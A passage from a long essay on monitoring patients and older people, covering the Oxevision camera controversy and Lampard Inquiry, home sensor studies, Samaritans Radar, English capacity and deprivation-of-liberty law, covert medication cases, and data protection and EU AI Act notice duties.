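She complained to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints that the NHS has not resolved. It partly upheld her complaint and told the trust to pay her £925. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, lists the four failings it found:

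1. The trust did not seek Miss B's consent to the monitoring.
2. It did not give her adequate information about the technology.
3. It did not turn the camera off when she asked.
4. It did not keep good enough records to explain how it had used the system in her care.

Rebecca Hilsenrath, the ombudsman's chief executive, said the trust's failure to be open had made a distressed patient more anxious and "undermined her trust". The trust apologised and said it was changing how it sought consent.

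Stop Oxevision, a campaign group of people with experience of psychiatric care, dates the order to pay compensation to March 2026 in its *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), while Williamson dates the decision to April. The group published its article about the payment on 29 April, so the ombudsman may have decided the case in March and the news may have come out in April.

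The decision concerns one patient, so it can't show how often the cameras make people worse. Miss B was also seriously ill, and nobody can know exactly how anxious she would have been on the same ward without a camera. Still, an independent body found that poorly explained monitoring harmed someone it was meant to protect, which is stronger evidence than critics of home sensors usually have.

Transparency would have solved only some of Miss B's problems, although Hilsenrath blamed the lack of it. A clear leaflet could have told her what the camera recorded and who could see it, but she would still have felt watched in the shower. Staff would have had to turn the camera off when she asked, or at least stop hurrying her, to prevent that.

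Another patient also found that objecting made things worse. She told Novara Media that staff treated her as unreasonably difficult and showed no concern about how much the camera distressed her. A man with dementia who keeps unplugging a sensor could easily get the same treatment.

### How the trust and the regulators responded

After the decision on Miss B, the Essex trust held what it called a rapid review. According to Stop Oxevision, the trust considered pausing the system but chose to keep it with new controls. The cameras are now off unless a patient gives informed consent.

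NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to mental health trusts about the cameras in September 2023. In February 2025 it published principles to help clinicians decide whether a digital device is appropriate, effective and the least restrictive way to care for someone. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) recounts that NHS England also referred ten trusts to CQC after the campaigners reviewed how trusts were using the system. The group argues that regulators spent years passing responsibility to one another while patients did the work unpaid, and its statement includes a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of that work.

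CQC's guide, updated in August 2025, rules out using these systems for covert surveillance. Patients and staff must know that the systems are in use, for example from signs that name the person in charge and give their contact details. CQC also expects a care plan or risk assessment for each patient, and says the purpose of the systems must not be to reduce staff numbers.

A sign is a fairly weak way of telling someone that they are being monitored. A person in the middle of a psychotic episode may not read it, and a woman with dementia may read it ten times a day without connecting it to the monitoring device on the ceiling. It at least gives relatives and visiting professionals something to ask about.

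NHS England and CQC take slightly different positions on consent. NHS England told the BBC that trusts should use these systems only within the law and with the consent of patients and families. For patients detained under mental health law, CQC asks only that providers follow the law's code of practice and consider the patients' views. For everyone else, it expects consent or a best-interests assessment. So a detained patient may have a camera in her room even if she knows about it and objects.

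The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, has opened an investigation into LIO. Campaigners had asked it to examine whether the company lawfully collects, keeps and uses patient data. Bridgehead Communications, which catalogues press coverage, lists a 19 June 2026 *Guardian* report on the investigation.

Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, thinks better consent procedures will not be enough. She told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all", because asking for it becomes a formality if there is no good clinical reason to film someone all day. She is right that a consent form doesn't make a camera useful, so the hospital first has to show that the camera does some good.

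### Whether the cameras make patients safer

LIO argues that an unmonitored bedroom is dangerous for someone at risk of suicide, and that its system lets staff intervene in time. It told Williamson that on the Essex trust's wards alone, Oxevision had flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 of self-harm. Cozens told the inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients might otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said it had helped prevent falls on a dementia ward.

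One good argument for the cameras doesn't depend on these figures. Even without a camera, a patient at risk doesn't have undisturbed privacy at night, because a nurse comes to check on her. Oxford Health noted in the procedure for its pilot that such checks can disturb sleep and damage the relationship between patients and staff. Some patients may prefer a silent pulse reading to a nurse at the door, and others may prefer the nurse, which is a reason to let them choose.

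The incident figures are less persuasive than they look. They count occasions when the system raised an alert or supported a response, and could include cases where a nurse was already on her way to the room when the alert sounded. They don't show how many of those patients the staff would have found anyway on their rounds, how many alerts were false, or how many emergencies the system missed.

Critics also cite deaths among monitored patients. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, citing the *Guardian*, says that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while Oxevision was monitoring them. The article notes that this doesn't prove the system caused the deaths. Hospitals may use the cameras most for the patients at greatest risk, so some deaths among them would be likely even if the cameras helped.

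A comparison between similar wards or patients with and without the cameras, preferably in a randomised trial, would settle this. GMJ News' *Mental Health Monitoring Tech Lacks Clinical Evidence, UK Inquiry Finds* (2026) reports expert testimony that no peer-reviewed clinical trial has shown that Oxevision prevents harm. This was evidence given to the inquiry, not a finding by it, despite the headline. The Lampard Inquiry (2026) also commissioned two statisticians, Dr Christodoulou and Professor Donnelly, to appraise the scientific evidence for the system, and on 23 July questioned them about their report.

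Researchers have also disagreed over a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Stop Oxevision promotes a critique whose title states that the system had no statistically significant association with four of five measures of patient safety. Small studies can easily miss a real benefit, so this doesn't prove that the system fails on those four. But the one favourable result isn't strong evidence either, because a system with no effect on any of five unrelated measures would still have about a 23% chance of passing the usual test of significance on at least one.

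Oxevision may therefore save lives, and some of the alerts that LIO counts probably brought help to someone who needed it. But the evidence so far is too weak to justify filming people in their bedrooms when they have said no.

### What the Lampard Inquiry has heard

In October 2025 the Lampard Inquiry heard from campaigners about privacy and recovery, and from Zephan Trent, the Essex trust's director of strategy (*Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025*, 2025). That December, lawyers for patients and families asked the inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, for an interim recommendation that the trust stop using the cameras in bedrooms within three months. She replied that she wanted more evidence first, but would not hesitate to recommend this if she thought it necessary.

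She heard more evidence over three weeks in July 2026 from staff, bereaved families, other trusts, a mental health nurse and the two statisticians. Further hearings began on 5 October. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* reports her saying that she would make interim recommendations about anything that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", and that the evidence could have implications for mental health wards across the country.

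On 20 October Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked Lampard to recommend suspending Oxevision throughout England. Brenda Campbell, representing other families, wanted it removed from bedrooms and wards altogether. A day later Lampard had not yet made an interim recommendation, and Stop Oxevision was still calling for one. Her final recommendations are not due until 2028.

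### Tenants who hurried in the bathroom

People in their own homes have reacted to alerts in a similar way to Miss B in hospital. Clara Berridge, an American researcher on ageing, studied apartment buildings for older people on low incomes, where the housing organisation offered tenants motion sensors. The sensors tracked daily routines and alerted staff when something looked wrong, such as an unusually long time in the bathroom, which could mean that someone had fallen.

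Berridge's *Active Subjects of Passive Monitoring* (2017) describes tenants who changed their habits to avoid triggering alerts, including by rushing in the bathroom. Her evidence comes from interviews, so it shows that this happens but not how often. She didn't measure whether hurrying made anyone fall, but hurrying on a wet bathroom floor is risky for an older person, so a device meant to detect falls could cause one.

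The changed habits also make the data less reliable. If the father learns to leave the bathroom within ten minutes, the system records ten-minute visits as his normal routine. His daughter may conclude that he is managing well when he has stopped shaving properly.

For *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* (2016), Berridge interviewed 49 tenants, relatives and staff in six buildings where a sensor system had been available for six years. Staff often checked on a tenant after an alert without telling her that an alert was the reason. They worried that tenants would feel their privacy had been invaded and would turn against the system. The tenants had agreed to have the sensors, but staff knew that many of them did not understand how much the sensors could detect.

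A better-designed system could have avoided some of the rushing. It could have first asked through a speaker whether the tenant was all right, and called staff only if she didn't answer. She could then have taken a long bath and only had to say one word. Some people would dislike a voice in the bathroom even more than a knock at the door, so they would need to be able to turn it off.

### Samaritans Radar

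In October 2014 the Samaritans, a British charity best known for its helpline, launched a free service called Samaritans Radar. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up. The service then scanned the tweets of everyone that person followed for phrases such as "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support.

The charity's service did not notify the people whose tweets it monitored, so a subscriber who followed 500 accounts could have 500 people checked for signs of distress without their knowledge. The charity meant well, and its reasoning was sensible enough, since a friend's cry for help is easy to miss among hundreds of other posts.

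Many of the people the Samaritans hoped to help were angry. Some used Twitter to talk frankly about mental illness with others who had experienced it, and said they would now feel less able to do so. Critics also pointed out that a stalker or an abusive former partner could sign up as easily as a friend, and would get an email whenever his target was most distressed. The Samaritans defended the service by saying that the tweets were public, and then let people opt out. They suspended it in early November, little more than a week after the launch, and closed it permanently in 2015.

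The service closed before anyone could measure how much harm it did. People feared danger from stalkers, but no cases were known. The service did damage people's trust, however, and the charity behind it depends on trust more than most charities do.

The alerts made public tweets more likely to be noticed, so it is not enough to defend the alerts by saying that the tweets were public. Someone who posts at two in the morning that she hates herself knows that people may read it, but she expects most of them to be asleep or to scroll past. She does not expect software to pick out that tweet and send it to someone who has asked for such alerts. The father with the audio pod in his kitchen is in a similar position.

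The Samaritans could have reversed the arrangement by letting people who were worried about themselves sign up and choose which friends would get an alert. A stalker could not then have enrolled his victim, though the service would have monitored far fewer accounts and missed people who never signed up.

### Which harms telling or asking would have prevented

These harms have different causes, so they need different remedies. Some came from secrecy, or from explanations so poor that they had much the same effect. Others came from the monitoring itself and would have occurred even if it had been fully disclosed. The most serious allegations are that staff relied on a monitor when they should have gone to see the patient.

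| Harm | Main cause | Would telling the person have prevented it? | Would asking have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss B did not know whether the camera was recording her | Secrecy | Yes, if staff had known the answer | Not unless they also explained the camera |
| Miss B felt constantly watched | The monitoring itself | No | Largely, if staff had asked for her agreement and accepted a refusal |
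| Tenants rushed in the bathroom | The monitoring itself | No, because they rushed to avoid alerts they knew about | Partly, if the system had checked with them before alerting staff |
| Twitter users lost confidence in a place where they spoke openly | Secrecy | Only partly, since they might still have stopped posting | Yes, if only those who agreed had been included |
| Staff failed to respond to alerts | Monitoring in place of human contact | No | Yes, if a person had gone to the room to ask |

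Some cases in this table offer limited support for covert monitoring. Miss B and the tenants suffered because they knew about the sensors, so well-hidden sensors would have spared them that distress, but only until staff acted on an alert. A nurse who appears after every long shower soon reveals the monitoring. Berridge's housing staff avoided this by concealing why they had called, but they could do so only because the tenants didn't fully understand the system.

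People who are distressed by the monitoring itself therefore need to be able to change it, as well as be told about it. They might want a longer time limit in the bathroom, a camera that is turned off at night or a sensor that stays in the hall. If none of these is safe enough, staff can at least explain why and visit more often.

Human contact is harder to restore because a hospital can lose it gradually without anyone deciding to. The trusts' written procedures generally say that Oxevision adds to staff observations and doesn't replace them. Mant argued at the October hearing that in practice staff had relied on the monitors instead of visiting patients. Evah Marufu, East London's director of nursing, regards the system as a useful safety net, but she also told the inquiry that there is a continuing need to guard against staff relying on it in this way.

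Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021 in the Essex trust's care. According to Nina Ali, a solicitor whose firm represents her family, staff had muted the alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive. Even an honest explanation of the camera would not have helped her, because she needed someone to come into the room.

Telling someone about a monitor can make this kind of failure worse, because it gives them a reason to rely on the monitor. If the father believes his bed sensor will bring help within minutes, he may leave his pendant alarm in the kitchen and, if he falls, wait on the floor for his daughter, whose phone is off. An honest explanation therefore has to include who receives the alerts, at what hours, and what happens if nobody answers.

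One case can also involve several of these causes. Sophie Alderman was 27 when she took her own life at Rochford Hospital in Essex in August 2022. Her illness made her afraid of cameras and of people spying on her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says there was no clear record that Alderman understood or agreed to the camera in her bedroom, or that anyone had considered how it might affect her. Smith also says the system raised an alert that nobody answered.

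A careful explanation might have made Alderman less suspicious, or it might have confirmed her fears. Talking to her about cameras before anyone switched one on would have been more useful, because staff could have learned of her fear and arranged to check on her in person. Smith told the inquiry that patients at their most vulnerable need conversation, and "someone to ask, 'Are you OK? Do you need anything?'"

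## What the law says about capacity, best interests and notice

If a patient refuses a monitor in her room, what staff in England and Wales should do depends on whether she is able to make that decision, unless she is detained under mental health law, which has its own rules. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for that ability for people aged 16 and over and opens with five principles.

1. A person has capacity unless someone shows that she lacks it.
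2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her and failed.
3. Making an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.
4. Anything done or decided for someone who lacks capacity must be in her best interests.
5. Before acting, the decision-maker must consider whether something less restrictive of her rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively.

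The fifth principle is a duty to look for a less restrictive option. A care home doesn't have to choose one that would work much less well, but it breaks the rule if it never looks.

### Testing capacity for one sensor

Joan is a hypothetical 84-year-old with moderate dementia who lives in a care home. She has fallen twice on her way to the toilet at night. The home wants to put a motion sensor in her bedroom to alert a carer whenever she gets up.

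Joan's assessor first works out what she would need to know: that the sensor detects movement but takes no pictures, that a carer will come in when it goes off, and that without it she might lie on the floor until morning. She doesn't need to know how infrared works. The assessor should explain the relevant facts simply, at the time of day when Joan is most alert, perhaps with the sensor on the table in front of her.

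Joan must then be able to understand the information, remember it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by any means, including a nod. Forgetting the conversation by lunchtime doesn't disqualify her. If she can't do one of these things, the assessor asks whether the reason is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The Supreme Court confirmed this order in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), so an assessor shouldn't start from the diagnosis. If Joan can't decide because her son is standing over her, and not because of her dementia, she doesn't lack capacity under the Act.

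The Act ties the test to a particular matter at a particular time, so a note in Joan's file that she "lacks capacity" is incomplete unless it records which matter and when. Deciding about a bedroom camera would be different from deciding about a motion sensor, because she would have more to weigh. The same would be true if the manufacturer later added software that estimates how fast her dementia is progressing.

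### If Joan can decide and refuses

Joan might say that she knows she could fall again but has had enough of people coming into her room. She has given a reason and weighed it against the risk. The home may think her decision unwise, but it can't fit the sensor. Her daughter can't overrule her either, even with a power of attorney for health and welfare, because that power takes effect only when Joan lacks capacity.

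The home can still offer her a night light, a rail or a pendant alarm, and ask again after another fall. It can't hide a sensor and say that it acted in her best interests, because that standard is for people who can't decide for themselves.

### If Joan can't decide

Suppose instead that Joan insists, after several patient explanations, that the sensor is there to stop her husband, who died in 2009, from getting in. Because of her dementia, she can't use the information.

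English law gives relatives no general power to consent for an adult, so Joan's daughter doesn't automatically become the decision-maker. If Joan has no attorney or court-appointed deputy, the decision usually falls to whoever is providing the care. Carers who reasonably believe that Joan lacks capacity and that the sensor is in her best interests have the same protection from liability as if she had agreed.

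To reach that belief, they must work through a checklist. They may not rely merely on her age, appearance or condition. They must ask whether she is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when. Her confusion may, for example, come from an infection that antibiotics will clear in a week. As far as is reasonably practicable, they must allow and encourage her to take part in the decision. They must consider her beliefs, her values, and her past and present wishes and feelings, especially any she wrote down while she had capacity. They should also consult her family, her carers and anyone she has named, where practicable and appropriate.

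The Act doesn't rank these factors. Joan's fear of the sensor counts even though she is mistaken about it, because she isn't well cared for if she lies awake frightened. The home might put the sensor in the corridor, switch it on only between midnight and six, or have a carer take her to the toilet at two. If none of these would protect her nearly as well, the bedroom sensor could be in her best interests despite her objection.

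The checklist doesn't prohibit secrecy, but the duty to involve Joan makes it hard to justify. A home that hides the sensor has to explain why it wasn't practicable to let her take part. Expecting her to refuse isn't a good explanation, because her refusal is one of the things the home was supposed to consider.

### The argument that nobody should decide for her

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. In the committee's view, a poor result on a test of mental ability can't justify taking a decision away from someone. If nobody can work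 out what the person wants despite real effort, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on a judgment of their best interests.

Joan's case shows why this is attractive. A resident of the same age without dementia could refuse the sensor for a foolish reason, or for none, and nobody would test her capacity. Once the law lets others decide, a busy care home also has less reason to spend a third afternoon explaining the sensor.

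If Joan can't form any view about the sensor even with support, somebody must still choose, and interpreting her will then amounts to making a substitute decision. Her will and preferences can also conflict. She may have said for 20 years that she wanted to stay on her feet, and now refuse the sensor, even though it is what would most likely get her help after a fall. A supporter who has to decide which of these reflects what she really wants has a lot of power over her, and that power may be harder to see and challenge than the power of someone who openly decides for her.

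For someone with no discernible view, the two approaches would probably lead to much the same decision. They differ when a person who fails the capacity test clearly says no. The convention isn't part of UK domestic law and the committee's interpretation doesn't bind British courts, so for now the courts apply the 2005 Act. The committee is still right that failing the test isn't enough reason by itself to override a refusal.

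Ontario's Health Care Consent Act of 1996 takes a middle course. Under the Act, a person is capable if she can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. If she can't, the Act ranks the people who may decide for her, with guardians and attorneys ahead of spouses, and spouses ahead of children. The substitute must follow any applicable wish she expressed while capable, and may decide by her best interests only if there is no such wish. In England such a wish would usually be one weighty factor among several. A person found incapable can challenge the finding before Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal. The Act covers treatment, care-home admission and personal assistance in care homes, so it may not apply to a sensor that a daughter buys for her father's house. Canada entered a reservation to Article 12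 so that it could keep substitute decision-making.

### When monitoring helps to deprive someone of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from arbitrary detention. A person is deprived of liberty under Article 5 if she is confined to a restricted space for a significant time, she has not validly consented, and the state is responsible. A sensor that only records doesn't confine anyone, but if its alerts bring a carer who turns Joan round every time she heads for the front door, the sensor is part of how the home keeps her in.

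Between 2014 and June 2026, courts applied the "acid test" from the Supreme Court case *Cheshire West*, under which a person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. If she lacked capacity to agree to her living arrangements, it made no difference whether she was content. A resident who liked her care home and had never tried to leave could therefore count as deprived of her liberty, and round-the-clock sensors helped to show continuous supervision.

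On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in a case known as *AGNI*, brought by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland. *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, on barrister Alex Ruck Keene's website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reproduces the core of the judgment. Courts must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff carry them out, and no single factor is decisive. Someone who lacks legal capacity can still validly consent for this purpose if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her circumstances and shows that she accepts them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The judges listed electronic monitoring, sedatives and physical restraints among the measures that carers may overuse, misuse or abuse.

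The Department of Health and Social Care issued the guidance *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* on 15 June 2026. It lists factors for deciding whether someone is deprived of liberty, including how normal the arrangements are, what they are for and whether the person objects. Restrictions would have to be greater to deprive someone of liberty at home than elsewhere. Trying to leave or pushing staff away can count as an objection, and compliance isn't automatically consent. The guidance says staff should ask "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?"

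Joan is unlikely to be deprived of her liberty if she is settled and an alert only prompts someone to bring her walking frame, but she may well be if carers steer her back to bed while she fights them.

Because a person's attitude now carries more weight, secrecy matters more than it did under the acid test. Joan can't object to a sensor she doesn't know about, so the assessor can't infer from her calm that she accepts it. The judges also held that an assessment has to start by identifying what the person is consenting to, and it is hard to see how that could include a device hidden from her. The guidance treats giving medicine covertly to someone who objects to it as a sign of objection. Hiding a sensor because staff expect a protest should count as a sign of objection too, although neither the judgment nor the guidance makes that point.

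Courts have since been working out the limits. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes Judge Burrows's decision in *AR* as the most comprehensive application of the new test by a trial judge up to early September. In October Judge Hilder considered the case of a woman known as BW, who was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed this was not a marginal case and regarded BW as exactly the kind of person for whom the state must provide safeguards.

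People who seem content may lose those safeguards. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* quotes three charities that took part in the case calling the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The UN committee might partly welcome the ruling, because it gives legal effect to the views of people who fail a capacity test. But a resident's acceptance can now remove the independent check on her care, while her refusal triggers the check but doesn't decide the outcome. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, points out that nobody can appeal the ruling to the European Court of Human Rights, because it did not decide any particular person's rights.

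The safeguards themselves have not changed yet. Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a hospital or care home that deprives someone of liberty must get authorisation from the local authority, which arranges assessments and appoints a representative for the person. The person can challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity. In other settings, a court must give the authorisation. Parliament passed a replacement, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019, but no government has brought it into force. In June 2026 the British Institute of Human Rights, in *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies*, expected a consultation on it during the year, while Chambers and Partners' *Supreme Court judgment on deprivation of liberty* described its future scope as unclear after the ruling. Annual official statistics on the old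 system still came out in November.

Monitoring must respect a person's private life even when it does not deprive them of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes a case about twin sisters, PK and MK, in which Judge Burrows considered what the Article 8 right to private life requires once a court has found that someone is not deprived of liberty. For sensors, this right may become more important than the Article 5 right to liberty, since most sensors monitor people without confining them.

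### Medicine hidden in food

English courts have said far more about secret medication than about secret sensors. The clearest guidance came in the 2016 case *AG v BMBC*. *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, sets out the case. AG was 92 and lived in a care home, where staff had been secretly giving her sedatives, first promethazine and from February 2015 diazepam, apparently without harming her. This came to light only through a challenge to the authorisation for her detention. No family member, representative or social worker appears to have taken part in the decision, nobody had arranged to review it, and the home seems not to have told the local authority about the change of drug.

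District Judge Bellamy called covert medication a serious interference with a person's autonomy and right to self-determination. He accepted that carers may use it only in exceptional circumstances, and he set out how they should decide on, record and review its use. His decision doesn't bind other courts. Later that year, in *Re AB*, the Court of Protection approved deceiving a woman who lacked capacity so that she would take her medication. Ruck Keene, in *Court of Protection approves administration of medication by deception*, considers that judgment too dependent on its facts to offer much immediate practical guidance.

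The Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)* (2024) describes most of the six-year litigation over A. A was born in 1998 and has a mild learning disability, autism and epilepsy. Her ovaries do not work normally, so without hormones she would not go through puberty. She refused to take them. Judge Moir, the first judge, found that A's mother had either failed to encourage her to take them or dissuaded her. In April 2019 the court moved A to a care home, where she kept refusing. In 2020 the court suspended contact with her mother, and that September it authorised covert treatment. From December staff offered A the tablets every day and, when she said no, crushed them into her food.

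The court also kept the order from A's mother and her lawyers, because the mother might have told A, and it heard the matter in closed sessions for two years. Mr Justice Poole, who took over in 2022, observed that this had left nobody in the case to oppose the plan, and so no prospect of an appeal court reviewing it. Within weeks he told the mother about the order but barred her from telling A. He also asked the local authority and the hospital trust to plan a transition to open medication, but they never drew up that plan.

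By 2024 A had gone through puberty, which can't be reversed. She still needed hormones to protect her bones and heart, and would for life, so secret treatment had no natural end. Her doctor compared telling her to stepping on a landmine on purpose when it might be possible to find a way through the minefield. Poole didn't believe there was a safe way through. "All it takes is for one person to make one mistake on one day," he wrote. If she was likely to find out anyway, it was better to prepare her, and honesty also gave the best chance that she would agree to the treatment.

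In March 2024 Poole decided that A should go home, the covert medication should stop and someone should tell her about it. The local authority and the Official Solicitor, who represented A, appealed with the hospital trust's support. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeals on 23 May. It thought Poole should ideally have warned the parties that he was considering an outcome none of them had asked for, but held that the process was not unfair and found no fault in his overall approach.

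A went home on 5 July. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the hearing that October, reports that A was taking the hormones daily by choice, which Poole had thought unlikely. Her mother's lawyer said that her mother had persuaded her within a day, after others had tried for five years. A told the judge that nobody should have given her the hormones secretly.

A single case can't show that honesty changed the outcome, because A had also returned to her home and her mother. A blood test in September didn't show the expected hormone levels, although a doctor said her illness at the time made it unreliable. The secret treatment had also given her a permanent benefit that open offers had not. But the professionals had predicted that she would refuse the hormones if they stopped hiding them, and by October that prediction looked wrong.

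### What the same conditions would demand of a hidden sensor

The Court of Appeal declined to give general guidance on covert medication, so the conditions below come from two judges. The last is from Poole. The others are from Bellamy and include guidance he endorsed from the local authority. The right-hand column applies the conditions to monitoring, which neither judge was considering.

| Condition for covert medication | Equivalent for a hidden sensor |
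|---|---|
| The person lacks capacity for this decision, and the circumstances are exceptional | Someone has assessed whether she can decide about this sensor |
| Professionals and family hold a best-interests meeting first, except in an emergency | Neither the daughter nor the care home decides alone |
| Her records contain the decision and a plan for managing it | The plan names what the sensor collects, who sees it and what they will do |
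| Her representative and the authorising body know about it | Somebody independent knows and can challenge it |
| Reviews take place regularly and after any change of treatment | New software, or a new recipient of the data, prompts a review |
| If people disagree, the case goes to court straight away | The same |
| Those responsible plan how it will end before it begins | There is a date for removing the sensor and a decision about telling her |

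Covert monitoring most resembles covert medication in how secrecy goes wrong. Both work only while the person doesn't know, both require other people to keep the secret, and both tend to continue because stopping raises awkward questions. AG's home also shows how easily staff can come to treat a secret measure as routine. A sensor needs even less attention than a tablet, which someone has to hide in food each morning.

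A sensor is in some respects easier to defend than medication. It puts nothing into the body, and a family can switch it off without causing bleeding or hot flushes. These are good reasons to require less evidence of benefit for a corridor motion detector than for diazepam, though perhaps not for a bedroom camera.

In other respects, covert monitoring is harder to defend than covert medication. A doctor had prescribed A's hormones for a diagnosed condition and they worked as intended, whereas home trials of sensors have not shown a clear benefit. A sensor also helps only if somebody responds. Unlike medication, it may record a visiting neighbour or leave data that an insurer might want later. Monitoring usually has more alternatives too, such as asking, visiting or fitting the sensor openly, so it is harder to show that nothing less restrictive would do.

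A's carers knew that she objected because they offered her the tablets every day before hiding them. Families who hide a sensor have often never asked the person about it. If the courts' reasoning applies to monitoring at all, it implies at least that someone must offer the sensor openly before it is hidden, more than once and in a way the person can follow, and must keep offering it.

### The right to private life and the duty to give notice

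Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and the home. Public bodies may interfere only if they have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as protecting health, and the interference is proportionate. These rules bind NHS hospitals and councils, and care homes when a council arranges or pays for the care. In his comment on AG's case, Ruck Keene argues that carers who skip the steps in the Mental Capacity Act can't justify the interference and lose their protection from liability.

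The European Court of Human Rights has not banned hidden cameras outright. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), it found no violation where a supermarket that suspected serious theft had secretly filmed its tills for ten days. But the court said that only an overriding need to protect important interests could justify giving no notice, and that people's expectation of privacy is very high in places such as lavatories. A hidden camera in a father's bedroom for six months would be much harder to defend.

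Article 8 doesn't bind the daughter directly, but it requires states to protect people even from their own relatives. In *Söderman v Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. Sweden violated her rights because its law gave her no effective remedy. The case shows that the law can apply to a camera in a family home, but the stepfather's motives were nothing like the daughter's, and the case doesn't show that her camera is unlawful.

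Data protection law is more specific. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, an organisation that collects data from Joan must tell her who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. It must use clear, plain language that she can understand. A care home may have a lawful ground for using her health data without consent, for example to provide care, but it still has to tell her.

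British law makes exceptions to the duty to give notice, including where notice would prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. This could cover a home that suspects a carer of hitting residents. There is no general exception for monitoring that would upset the person or that she would refuse. If Joan can't follow even a simple explanation, the home should still tell her about the monitoring and also inform whoever represents her.

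The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so a daughter who watches her father on a home camera through her phone may fall outside it. It does cover a company that stores the recordings or analyses them for its own purposes. That company could then have a duty to tell the father, even though it deals only with his daughter, and an explanation in her app would be a poor way to do so.

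### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act doesn't govern a system used only in Britain, but many care products are sold in both markets. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A similar ban covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. A companion robot that exploited a lonely man's confusion to get him to sign over his savings would clearly be banned. A hidden sensor that counts his falls probably wouldn't be, because it isn't designed to change what he does.

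An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left most of the transparency duties in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the later date for AI in regulated products.

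| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful deception and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
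| Duties for high-risk AI in products that existing EU product law covers | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people about emotion recognition is the most useful one for monitoring. If an audio pod infers low mood from the sound of a woman's voice, whoever deploys it professionally must now tell her. The duty probably doesn't cover software that infers low mood only from a transcript of her words, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. It probably doesn't cover a camera that looks for signs of pain either, because the Act treats pain as a physical state, not an emotion.

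An ordinary fall detector doesn't talk to Joan or read her emotions, so the AI Act's transparency rules don't require anyone to tell her it is there. For now, she has to rely on data protection law for that notice.

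## Consent, refusal and permission given in advance

Telling someone about a monitor doesn't settle what to do when he keeps taking it off. Liougas and colleagues describe such a man, Robert Jenkins, in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. He is a composite drawn from their research on location tracking in a hospital unit and a care home in Ontario. Jenkins is 83, has moderate dementia and loves gardening. He wanders between floors and onto the balcony without telling anyone, but he can't leave the building because staff keep the main doors locked.

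His care home buys a tracking system. A bracelet on each resident's wrist sends signals to beacons on the walls, and a screen at the nursing station shows where everyone is.

### How the bracelet ended up on his ankle

1. An administrator asks Mr Jenkins's daughter, who makes decisions for him, whether he may wear the bracelet. She agrees at once.
2. A care worker asks him to wear it and fastens it to his right arm. He admires his "new watch". So far nobody is hiding anything, and the monitoring is open towards his daughter, but he doesn't seem to know what the bracelet is.
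3. He starts tugging at it, sliding it off and leaving it in odd places. Staff put it back and tell him it is for his safety. They have little else to say, because their one-hour training session did not cover how to explain it to residents. He frowns and shakes his head. They check his skin for irritation and find none.
4. One afternoon a worker brings him the bracelet while he is tending some potted plants. He turns his back, shakes his head and clasps his hands together so that nobody can put it on. His face goes red and he breathes fast.
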